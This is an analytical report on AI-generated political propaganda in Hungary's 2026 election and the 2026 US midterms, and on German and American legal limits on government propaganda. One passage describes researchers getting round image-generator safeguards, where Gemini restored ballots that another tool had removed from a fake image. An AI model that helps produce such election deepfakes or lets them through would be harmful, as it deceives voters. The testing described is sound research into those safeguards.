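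The National Resistance Movement, a group aligned with Fidesz, sponsored the AI-made campaign. VSquare, an investigative outlet, found that a company behind the group's advertising had started with €7,500 in capital and soon spent hundreds of thousands of euros of undisclosed origin. Hunyadi and colleagues found that the group placed 76 Facebook advertisements for eight AI-generated videos between October 10 and December 4, 2025. One video showed Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, raving in a straitjacket. Meta removed 47 of the advertisements, but 18 of those had already run for at least a week, and the group had spent at least €64,300 on them. Meta also removed 21 of 30 versions of one video but left the other nine up, although the versions differed only in target audience.

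The most popular of the eight videos that the group advertised had 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people. Two others had 10 million each, and the least popular had 121,000. A ninth video, which the group did not advertise, had 28,000. All nine were cheap to make. Hunyadi and colleagues conclude that promotion decides how many people see a video. One unpromoted video is weak evidence, and the group may have spent its money on the videos it thought best, but the thousandfold gap between that video and the most popular one is hard to explain by quality alone.

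Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes several other tricks. When advertisements were removed, sponsors relaunched them almost at once and gained a few more hours of exposure each time. One Facebook page, "Not Our War", had only a few hundred followers but ran 380 advertisements. Other pages copied the look of smaller opposition parties and attacked Tisza's candidates. Telex journalists also found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that "liked" posts by Fidesz politicians. Fight Club had about 60,000 real members who liked such posts by hand, with modest results.

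Analysts disagree about how much the ban achieved. Arning, of the civil liberties group Liberties, argues that it moved paid political content to places where it is harder to trace. Political Capital accepts that this happened but judges that evasion did not make up for what Fidesz had lost. Enforcement also seems to have improved by the end of the campaign. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found that Meta took less than a day on average to respond to reported content, and one to two hours on election day. Google did worse, sending no written response when Political Capital reported 15 advertisements almost identical to ones Meta had removed.

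### The execution video and the invented program

Fidesz first campaigned on its record in office and on pre-election handouts. These did not change voters' views of public services and living standards, so the party turned to the war in Ukraine, saying that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the fighting.

In February 2026 Fidesz published a realistic AI-generated video in which a small girl waits for her father to come home from the war, while soldiers capture and execute him. The video had 714,000 views on the page of the party's Budapest branch and 842,000 on its national page. The National Resistance Movement promoted 15 versions of another AI video, which staged a telephone call between Magyar and von der Leyen. It reached hundreds of thousands of users before Meta removed it.

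Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" containing absurd promises, such as extra taxes on pets. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that a court ruled the claims about Tisza's austerity plans false, yet a tabloid-style newspaper repeating them went to every household in the country. AI made it easy to invent a party program, but distributing the claims nationwide took printing presses, postage and a willingness to disregard a court.

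Political Capital found that Fidesz-aligned actors made the overwhelming majority of such content. Production costs cannot explain this difference, since Tisza could have used the same tools at the same cost. Magyar needed fabricated scenes less because he was campaigning on hospitals, schools and corruption, which voters could see for themselves. He also had more to lose if caught faking something.

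### What voters made of it

Political Capital surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone between March 23 and 26, about two weeks before the vote. Of social media users, 73% had come across manipulative AI-generated political content (Krekó and colleagues, reporting the same survey, give this as 73% of respondents). The figure was 88% among Tisza supporters. Of those who had seen deepfakes, 37% said one had fooled them at some point, and 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. Ninety percent of respondents called the use of such content in politics entirely unacceptable, and 3% found it somewhat acceptable.

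These answers understate how often the videos deceived people, because those who never realized they had been deceived could not report it. Similarly, the figure may be higher for Tisza supporters because they were better at spotting AI content, or readier to suspect it, and not because they saw more of it.

The 90% figure is weak evidence that the videos failed, because people may condemn a technique that still works on them. In the American experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that disclosed that it was an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as human. No one has measured whether the Hungarian videos changed any votes.

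Opinion on the war is more informative, since the videos were meant to make people afraid of it. Surveys by the research institute Policy Solutions found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. In Political Capital's polling, 62% of the public rejected the idea that Kyiv and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, while 78% of government supporters accepted it. The campaign may have kept supporters loyal, but it did not spread the fear further.

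The same message had worked in 2022 without generative AI. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few weeks before that year's election, and Krekó says more than half of voters believed the opposition would send Hungarian men to the front. By 2026 Fidesz could illustrate the threat far more vividly, but Hungarians had lived next to the war for four years and it had not reached them. They could check the message against their own experience, and better production did not make up for that.

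Posting more did not help Fidesz either. It published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms. In the final week its politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts from mid-January to mid-March drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Chinese officials who flood Weibo with cheerful posts can rely on censors to delete the competing story, but Fidesz's posts had to compete with Magyar's on Facebook, where the algorithm favors posts that people react to.

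### Why Fidesz lost

Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to change the constitution. Fidesz and its small ally, the KDNP, won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk won the remaining six. Some early reports gave slightly different figures. Turnout was 77%.

Most of the people who have explained this result are Hungarian critics of Fidesz. Krekó's think tank published most of the research on the campaign, with EU funding. Urbán's organization had documented the capture of the media for years. Sándor Ésik, whose account appeared in the *Journal of Democracy*, is a lawyer and democracy activist, and Telex competes with the outlets it investigated. Readers can check these sources' counts of advertisements and views, but their explanations of why voters changed their minds are closer to informed opinion. The possible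 causes also all worked in the same direction, so we can't tell from one election how much each contributed.

**The economy and corruption.** Over the previous two years, Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU, hardly any growth, and billions in EU funds frozen because the government had breached the rule of law (Ésik 2026, *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*). Urbán began to doubt the power of propaganda before the vote, after hearing a podcast arguing that economic data can predict election results. She says the predictions turned out well, and she now thinks researchers like her somewhat overestimated the power of the government's media. This agrees with Guriev and Treisman's basic model, in which propaganda cannot save an incompetent leader after a bad year. Krekó is more skeptical, because Fidesz had spent years blaming domestic failures on Brussels, migrants or the financier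 George Soros, and voters had often believed it.

Magyar was a credible challenger to Fidesz. Earlier opposition had come mostly from a divided left, but he was a former Fidesz official who presented himself as patriotic and center-right, as Fidesz did, and campaigned in the countryside. Tisza won 30% of the vote in the 2024 European elections, only months after he launched it as a serious party. In June 2025, a Medián poll found that 53% of Hungarians considered him a competent potential prime minister, against 44% for Orbán, and that more people expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to.

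That poll came three months before Google stopped selling political advertising and before the most notorious AI videos, so Fidesz was already in trouble while it still bought 87% of the political advertising on the two platforms. The end of that advertising and the backlash against AI may have widened the defeat, but they did not start the party's decline.

Ésik argues that Fidesz kept most of the 2.8 million votes it had won in 2022 and lost because many habitual non-voters turned out against it. That probably overstates how many votes Fidesz kept. Hungary has roughly 7.5 million resident voters, so the party's 36.3% share at 77% turnout comes to only a little over 2 million votes. Even allowing for ballots from abroad, which the percentage leaves out, Fidesz seems to have lost several hundred thousand supporters.

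Still, the surge of new voters was real, and Urbán suspects propaganda helped cause it. She says researchers studied the people who believed government media and paid too little attention to those who saw it, disliked it and became politically active. If she is right, government media provoked a backlash, much as free access to a critical channel appeared to rally some government supporters in the Russian experiments.

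Urbán says it is hard to overestimate the importance of the end of online political advertising. Krekó is more cautious. He notes that Fidesz outspent every other party in Europe on online advertising in 2024 and still did worse than it had hoped, so more advertising might not have prevented its defeat in 2026.

**Independent online media.** Shortly before the vote, a former police captain, Bence Szabó, gave the investigative site Direkt36 a 90-minute interview on camera. He described how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza, and had used a police unit for child pornography cases to investigate two of the party's IT specialists. An army captain then told the press about a plan by Orbán's son for a military operation in Chad. As in Peru, the damage came through media that the government had not bought, and neither man could have reached the public so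 easily if Fidesz had captured every outlet. But only 22% of Hungarians say they trust most news most of the time, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, and much of the audience reads only outlets it agrees with. Some of those who watched Szabó had surely already decided to vote for Tisza.

Psychologists have found that describing a manipulation technique to people before they meet it, known as prebunking, helps them resist it. Magyar repeatedly announced smear campaigns before they began, using information from inside the Fidesz communications operation. He warned, for example, of an alleged sex video involving two prominent Tisza figures, and Political Capital thinks the warning may have discouraged parts of the pro-government media from making full use of the story. Hungarian experts and journalists gave similar warnings about Russian interference. In the March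 survey, almost half of respondents thought Russia was likely to interfere in the election, far more than expected interference from Ukraine or the EU.

The warnings cost almost nothing, and they made deception riskier by preparing voters to recognize it. Their effect is unclear. Fact-checkers at Lakmusz found that the Russian stories they examined never spread widely in Hungary, but the warnings may have stopped them or the stories may have been weak to begin with. Such warnings also require insiders willing to leak and outlets willing to publish what they say.

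Journalists published leaked details of calls in which the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, discussed EU sanctions with his Russian counterpart. The leaks damaged Fidesz's claim to be the defender of national sovereignty, and Magyar could now ask whether the party had itself put that sovereignty at risk.

**Distaste for AI content.** Urbán thinks that Fidesz began using AI too early and too crudely. She cites an image of a senior German politician, Manfred Weber, leading Magyar on a leash, which she says even an unsophisticated voter would suspect. Political Capital suggests that the videos may have made some Fidesz voters more skeptical too. This is plausible, but it rests on the survey, which shows disapproval and not changed votes. In April the think tank took Fidesz's 36% as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact, while its later study emphasizes how little the campaign persuaded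 anyone outside the party's base. Without a comparison group, the result is compatible with both conclusions.

**A party misled by its own polls.** Pollsters aligned with the government, including the Nézőpont Institute, showed Fidesz well ahead before the election. Political Capital argues that the leadership came to believe its own claim that it could not lose, and quotes a Fidesz politician who admitted afterward, "We deceived ourselves." Ésik describes the ruling camp openly ridiculing independent pollsters. The episode resembles a problem in the model by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, where censorship deprives a government of information it needs. In Hungary, Medián published that information, but the party had built a system that rewarded people for saying something else.

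Self-deception can explain why Fidesz was slow to respond, but not why voters left. The party did pay some attention to the evidence. It dropped the message about its achievements because that message was failing.

Fidesz turned to fabricated war scenes after its record and its handouts had failed to win people over. A party in that position would probably have lost with or without AI, so the defeat does not show that AI content repels voters. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because even a party with a large captured media system could not use cheap AI content to make up for years of inflation.

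### What the defeat undid

In December 2025 Hunyadi and colleagues thought that evading the advertising ban might work in an informational autocracy such as Hungary, where the ruling party dominated television and the press, but could backfire in a working democracy. Hungary turned out to behave more like a working democracy. Its independent press was smaller than the government's but still reached millions, and voters could remove a prime minister in an election.

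Fidesz's media system began to fall apart within months because the new government stopped paying for it. Russia's NTV survived as a business after its takeover, but many of Fidesz's outlets depended entirely on state advertising. The legal machinery remains: the regulator with its nine-year terms, the central fund for public television, and the power to exempt a merger by decree. Tisza can dismantle this machinery alone, because it has more than the two-thirds majority with which Fidesz created the system in 2010. It could also keep the machinery, and Political Capital warns against replacing one party's control of the media with another's.

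## United States, 2025–2026: an incumbent government with AI tools

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, as in Hungary seven months earlier, the party in power and its allies made most of the AI campaign content and lost badly. But President Donald Trump's government has far less control over the media than Fidesz had, and it depends on private companies for its AI tools.

Government bodies publish AI images, campaigns run AI advertisements, and officials pressure the companies that build AI models. Taxpayers fund the official posts, and donors fund most of the advertisements. Pressuring AI companies costs the government very little, and it could change the answers people get when they use chatbots in private.

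### AI images on official accounts

Trump posted AI-generated pictures during his 2024 campaign, and the White House's official accounts began doing the same after he returned to office in January 2025. In February, Trump posted a video that turned the Gaza Strip into a gilded Trump beach resort, matching his call to remove its Palestinian population, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump White House's relentless strategy to dominate news* (2025). In March, the White House posted a cartoon of a weeping woman being arrested by immigration officers, drawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In May, it posted a picture of Trump dressed as the pope.

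Few people would mistake these pictures for photographs, but an image the White House posted in January 2026 was harder to recognize as fake. Federal agents had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm, and the White House then posted an altered version in which she was sobbing. Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, answered critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue."

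Calling the posts memes is a fair defense of the pope picture but a poor one for a realistic picture of a real arrest, which viewers had no reason to take as a joke.

The government does face a backlash over some posts. In February 2026 a video on Trump's account that briefly showed Barack and Michelle Obama as apes came down within a day, after Republican senators joined in condemning it. The White House first defended the video, then blamed a staff member.

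The Washington Post reported that the administration designs its posts to stand out on a crowded internet. A provocative picture can reach people at lower cost because news outlets and angry opponents share it for free. The tactic does not require AI. The administration's digital team also posted a real photograph of chained men boarding a deportation flight.

The White House also gains reach by publishing material that looks like news. Columbia Journalism Review's *The White House Is Its Own Media Outlet* found that articles from the White House website appeared more often in Google News after Trump's second inauguration. Google said it had not recently changed how it handles government sites.

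The Department of Homeland Security confirmed in its inventory of AI uses, published in January 2026, that it uses Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly for public affairs work, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licenses. The inventory does not link the tools to particular posts.

The department's largest known publicity contract was for advertising, not AI tools. In February 2025 it agreed to pay two firms up to $200 million for advertisements about immigration and skipped the usual bidding, citing urgency, according to Axios' *2025's big ad spender* (2025). One firm had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, and the other was formed only days before the award. According to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025), Noem said Trump had told her, "I want you to thank me for closing the border."

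The ceiling on that one contract exceeds the estimated $187 million that all sponsors spent on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. The government was still buying ads in its own favor in the weeks before the vote. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that tracks political advertising, reported on October 1 that the government had spent $3.5 million on ads promoting the Trump administration.

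Most of these messages are not covert, because the government puts its name to them. Federal spending law also restricts government self-praise, and *Propaganda* (2025), from Senator Schiff's office, argued that giant banners of Trump on government buildings broke that law.

### AI advertisements in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project counts AI advertisements by looking for AI disclaimers, following reports by journalists and the tracking firm AdImpact, and checking ads that its coders find suspicious. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls the totals an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace.

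| Period covered | AI ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not reported | Under $50,000 |
| 2026 cycle, to May | 33 | About $20 million |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To October 11 | 220 | $137 million |
| Whole 2026 midterm campaign | Not reported | $187 million |

The last figure comes from Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

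The money in the table mainly paid for showing the ads, so it is a poor measure of what AI saved. By mid-October, average spending per AI ad was more than $600,000, and sponsors would have had to buy that airtime for an ordinary ad too. Even the final total for AI ads is less than 2% of all campaign advertising spending, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

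Lower production costs probably matter more in small races. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes a Republican strategist who says AI is now cheap enough for local groups and candidates for minor offices. In February, the Republican committee of a Virginia county released three AI-generated ads attacking the state's new governor.

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that Republican advertisers had sponsored 81% of the 220 ads by mid-October and Democrats 12%. Deck puts the Republican side's share for the whole campaign at 90%. More Republican than Democratic consultants say they use AI every day. Trump's posts may have encouraged this. A policy analyst told PolitiFact that the administration's regular use of AI imagery was a "normalizing force" for campaigns, which had earlier worried about the public's reaction.

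Some of the ads put false scenes around real facts. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing on a Bible in crayon. Dale Leal notes that the script used remarks Talarico had actually made. In Georgia, a group aligned with Senate Republicans showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, a reference to reports of his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Senate candidate, playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America."

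Many of these sponsors were trying to remove an incumbent. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes similar ads by the Republican challengers to the Democratic governors of New York and Pennsylvania. AI advertising in 2026 was therefore associated more with the Republican Party than with incumbency. The president had a closer financial link to the ads in a Kentucky House race, where a group backed by his political committee, MAGA Inc., ran deepfakes of the Democratic candidate.

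Only 27% of the 220 ads carried an AI disclaimer. No federal law specifically regulates AI in political advertising. By Solender's count, four states prohibit some deceptive uses and 27 others require some form of disclosure. Georgia does neither, so the Ossoff ads could legally run without a label. Research cited by The Express Tribune suggests that disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading people, which agrees with the chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues.

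In a survey of likely voters by a foundation linked to the political consultants' trade association, 95% said it was unacceptable to fabricate a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Hungarians expressed similar views.

The Wesleyan figures leave out campaign chatbots, which don't appear on television or in advertising databases. Campaigns have tried them since at least 2023, when Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and told people it was an AI. Reporters can check and correct the claims in an attack ad much more easily than those in thousands of private chatbot conversations.

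### The November result

Democrats won both chambers of Congress (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). They gained nine seats in the Senate and at least 45 in the House, where they won about 56% of the vote to the Republicans' 42%. Talarico, Ossoff and El-Sayed all won. According to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), voters were frustrated by high prices and the war in Iran, and concerned about government corruption.

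Nobody has published a measurement of the AI ads' effect on the vote, but a rough calculation suggests they were unlikely to decide it. Chen and colleagues estimated that online advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, $187 million would persuade 1.9 million people, while the Democrats' lead in House votes was about 17 million. Even this overstates AI's contribution, because ordinary ads in the same slots would have persuaded people too. The study of DC Weekly found no persuasive advantage for AI-written articles over the ones they replaced.

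The ads may have helped to mobilize voters and raise money. Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy, whose report is quoted in eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), think such material is better at this than at changing which candidate people choose. That is plausible, since AI conversations in the American and British experiments also moved supporters to act. If the ads did mobilize Republicans in 2026, the effect was far too small to save the party's majorities.

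### Buying power and the "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that its developers have not deliberately built partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. It also mentions an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders.

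In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors about how their models work and what uses the vendors forbid. Agencies also have to give users a way to report answers that break the principles, and they had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

If an agency decides that a model violates the order's principles and the vendor does not fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, but developers usually build their government and consumer products on the same underlying model, and training a separate one is expensive. A change made to satisfy a federal buyer could therefore reach the public too, although a company can also comply cheaply by changing only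 the instructions it gives the government's version.

Supporters can reasonably argue that the order protects citizens from manipulation by AI companies. Its text forbids partisan slant in either direction. Vendors can satisfy much of the order by disclosing their test results and the instructions they give their models, which would make hidden persuasion easier to detect.

The risk arises because an official who answers to the president decides whether an AI model's answer about the president is biased. Companies that want federal business might soften such answers before anyone complains, much as Russian media firms removed critical advertisements without any explicit order. The direct revenue at stake is modest for the largest AI companies, so they are most likely to do this if they also fear losing something bigger.

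Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

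The dispute did not involve persuasion. But the same reasoning would put the government in a strong position against a developer that refused to let officials use its model for propaganda, because the developer's power to refuse would count against it.

### What chatbots do with election falsehoods

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested how six AI chatbots handled false claims about elections. They based their questions on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, even when the researchers pressed them. The chatbots did make small mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only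 when party observers are present.

These tests are also some evidence about the effect of the purchasing order. Trump has made several of these claims himself, and chatbots were still contradicting them a year after he signed the order. The tests cannot show whether companies have softened their chatbots' answers on subjects the researchers didn't ask about.

The safeguards on images were much weaker. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When a tool from Runway, a video and image company, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary mail, the researchers uploaded the result to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. *The Second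 AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) also describes the safeguards as easy to bypass.

Some AI tools' safeguards weakened during the year. By October, Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT's safeguards improved, and by then it responded to such requests with cartoons.

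Most of the chatbots also failed to recognize fakes, including pictures they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools. This failure may be more useful to an incumbent than the ability to make fakes, which a government with its own software licenses already has. The failure would make a tape like the one that brought down Fujimori easier to deny.

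The government has meanwhile cut back its work against election interference. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, paused its election security work. Officials argued that such programs had drifted into policing Americans' speech. Sources in DiMolfetta (2026), *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, said that by October 2026 cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened. The cuts leave fewer officials whose job is to say publicly that a story is fake. They do not directly help an incumbent lie to voters, because the programs dealt mainly with foreign deception.

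### Manipulation, or loud politics?

One can read these two years as the early stage of rule by manipulation. The president's staff altered a photograph of a woman under arrest, a department paid for advertisements thanking the president, and the government punished an AI company that set limits on its products. By the test that Guriev and Treisman's model suggests, the most serious evidence is pressure on critics, and AI played little part in that pressure.

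In July 2025 the media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over an interview on its CBS network, while it needed federal approval for a merger. The government approved the merger a few weeks later. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened ABC stations over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his show within hours. Reporters Without Borders has asked the incoming Congress to impeach Carr for punishing outlets critical of the president, as Deck noted. Hungary's Media Council used its power over mergers and licenses in a similar way.

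The other reading is that Trump's government is unusually loud and partisan, but critics can still answer it. Kimmel was back on the air in less than a week. News outlets exposed the altered photograph within hours. In November 2026 a judge let *The Atlantic* seek government records to defend itself against a lawsuit by the FBI director, Kash Patel. Most importantly, the president's party could not persuade voters to overlook high prices and lost both chambers of Congress by a wide margin.

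The second reading fits the evidence on persuasion better. None of the AI content seems to have helped the government much, and most of it was too crude or too public to deceive people for long. But the election does not refute the first reading, because pressure on broadcasters and AI companies does not depend on winning votes in the short run. Trump keeps the purchasing order and the Pentagon's designation for as long as the courts allow, and he can veto any bill that would repeal them. His successor, from either party, could inherit both.

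## Courts, auditors and media law as limits on government propaganda

In October 2026, two federal judges ordered the Trump administration to stop running publicly funded ads that praised the president. Many democracies have rules against such ads, because otherwise an incumbent could campaign with taxes paid partly by the opposition's supporters. The rules differ in what they forbid, who enforces them and what the penalties are, so some work better than others against content that costs almost nothing to make.

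### Germany: when information becomes campaigning

Before Germany's parliamentary election of October 1976, the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats used public money for newspaper ads, leaflets and brochures about the government's achievements. The opposition Christian Democrats sued, and in March 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had unlawfully intervened in the campaign.

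The court accepted that a government may explain its policies, even in a favorable light, because citizens need to know about policies to judge them. But the information must not become election advertising. Judges distinguish the two by content (whether the government attacks rival parties or asks for votes), form (whether presentation outweighs the facts) and timing (whether the government publishes more as the vote approaches). In the last phase before an election, the government must stop publishing reports on its own successes, though it may still tell people what they urgently need to know. It must also take precautions to keep friendly parties from handing out its brochures as campaign material.

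State courts adopted the rule. The Staatsgerichtshof Bremen (1983), that state's constitutional court, held that a state government must also stay out of federal elections and those of other states. A case before the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, the constitutional court of the Saarland, shows how easy it was to trace printed propaganda. The opposition complained about a January 1980 issue of a government leaflet, which had cost about 85,000 marks from a publicity budget of 650,000 marks for the year.

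Later rulings restricted official statements regardless of spending. In November 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, published a press release on her ministry's website that called for showing a "red card" to the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2018) ruled that she had violated the party's right to equal opportunity. In February 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel told a press conference in South Africa that the election of a state premier with AfD votes was unforgivable and had to be undone, and the government put her remarks on its website. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) ruled that this also violated the AfD's rights.

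Both statements cost almost nothing. The offense was using the authority and channels of public office against a political competitor. A ministry that published a thousand AI-written articles attacking the opposition would therefore break the German rule even if the articles cost nothing to produce.

The rule's main weakness is that the court can only declare a violation. The 1977 ruling came five months after the election and did not change the result. The ruling on Merkel came 28 months after she spoke, when she was no longer in office. German governments generally obey such rulings, but one that didn't mind losing in court could campaign as it liked and accept the verdict later. A party also has to know that the government is behind a message before it can sue, so the rule does little against covert propaganda.

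Some lawyers think the rule goes too far. Astrid Wallrabenstein, one of the judges in the Merkel case, dissented because voters know ministers are party politicians and don't expect them to be neutral. The strict version also protects parties hostile to democracy from ministers who want to warn against them.

### The American ban on "publicity or propaganda"

Since 1951, Congress has put a similar ban into most of its spending laws, barring agencies from using the money for "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress has not authorized. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decides case by case what that covers. It objects to material that is purely partisan, glorifies an agency or its officials, or hides the government's role from its audience.

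In the best-known case of hidden authorship, local television stations received finished news reports in 2004 about a new drug benefit in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. One ended, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Ryan was a contractor for the Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff had also written introductions for the stations' anchors to read. The reports went to 126 stations and targeted 41 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mock News on Medicare Called Illegal*.

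The department had told the stations who made the videos, but GAO ruled that this was not enough because the viewers did not know. It reached the same conclusion about reports on marijuana from the White House drug policy office. In *Video News Releases*, testimony to the Senate, the GAO lawyer Poling (2005) explained that the method worked because stations in small markets had little money and a finished report saved them the cost of making one. The government, in turn, reached viewers without paying for airtime. Local stations are no richer today, and AI would let a government make a different report for each of them at almost no extra cost.

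The White House rejected GAO's ruling. The president's budget director reminded agencies in *Use of Government Funds for Video News Releases* (Bolten, 2005) that the Justice Department, not GAO, interprets the law for the executive branch. The Justice Department held that hiding the source is unlawful only if the message argues for a point of view, which would let an agency secretly supply purely informational news reports.

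The exemption allows more than it seems to. In the British chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive. A government could choose only true, flattering facts, distribute them under a reporter's name, and claim it had merely informed the public.

The penalties are weak too. A willful breach can bring up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but GAO did not find the Medicare breach willful, according to The Vindicator's *GAO rules news spots violated federal law*. The department stopped distributing the videos. A 2005 Senate bill would have required an announcement that the government had produced such material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*.

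### A nearly free campaign

The next prominent case involved almost no spending. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted public support for a rule protecting streams and wetlands. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message at the same moment on the accounts of everyone who signed up. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and expressed support for the agency's efforts. It appeared on 980 accounts, with about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

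GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) treated this as covert propaganda. The people who signed up knew that the agency had written the message, but their friends saw only a friend's opinion. GAO also told the agency to work out what the breach had cost, but it couldn't give an exact figure because its staff did not record their time by project. The agency had spent $64,610 on videos and graphics for the rule, but these did not seem to be part of the breach.

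In its reply, EPA (2016) denied breaking the law. It argued that the supporters could have rewritten the message and that any spending on them was "nominal". It also pointed out that GAO had earlier approved a multimillion-dollar Defense Department program that gave talking points to retired officers working as media analysts. GAO had found no evidence that the department hid its role or paid the analysts for praise. EPA took no disciplinary action and closed the matter.

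The comparison with the officers shows that GAO's test does not depend on how much an agency spends. According to Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit group, GAO has told agencies that there is no minimum amount and that even a like or a retweet can count. So the ban can apply to AI-written propaganda however little it costs. But because the ban is still a rule about spending, an agency accused of almost free propaganda has an argument that the German government would not have.

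The ban also allows a good deal of partisanship. GAO (2019) cleared an EPA tweet in which the agency named a party and wrote that its senators had failed to block a nominee, because the tweet was connected to the agency's official business.

GAO's position has weakened since then. *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) codes its rulings on spending law since 2001. Agencies used to ask GAO for advice before they spent money, but under the second Trump administration none had asked for a formal ruling by July 2026. Members of Congress from both parties used to request rulings on presidents of their own party, and now they ask only about presidents of the other party. The House Appropriations Committee has voted two years in a row to cut GAO's budget.

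Rulings can also take years. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that the department had broken the law by creating a Disinformation Governance Board four years earlier, under President Biden.

People other than judges and auditors sometimes act faster. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Homeland Security made an airport video in which Secretary Kristi Noem blamed Democrats. Experts thought the video was unlawful but that penalties were unlikely, according to Michigan Public's *Legal experts say Kristi Noem's airport video breaks the law* (2025). Several airports refused to play it. Five months later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were asking GAO to add another such video to its unfinished review of the department.

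A court also stopped the government from putting partisan messages about the shutdown into civil servants' emails. According to Public Citizen, a group whose lawyers worked on the case, the government cannot force employees to speak for it. That protection belongs to the employees, so it would not apply if the government sent the same messages through a chatbot.

### The ads before the 2026 midterms

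In September 2026 the US government began airing television ads about Trump that ended with a notice that the government had paid for them. One presented him as a tireless fighter against communism, and another celebrated the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The $20 million budget came from Customs and Border Protection, according to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026).

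Because of the notice, the ads were not covert, so the question was whether they were partisan. The White House compared them to earlier presidents' public service announcements, but some legal experts rejected that defense in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026). Bob Bauer, White House counsel under Barack Obama, argued in *The Illegality of Trump’s Taxpayer-Funded “Public Service Announcements”* (2026) that the ads were illegal but that any consequences would probably depend on Congress.

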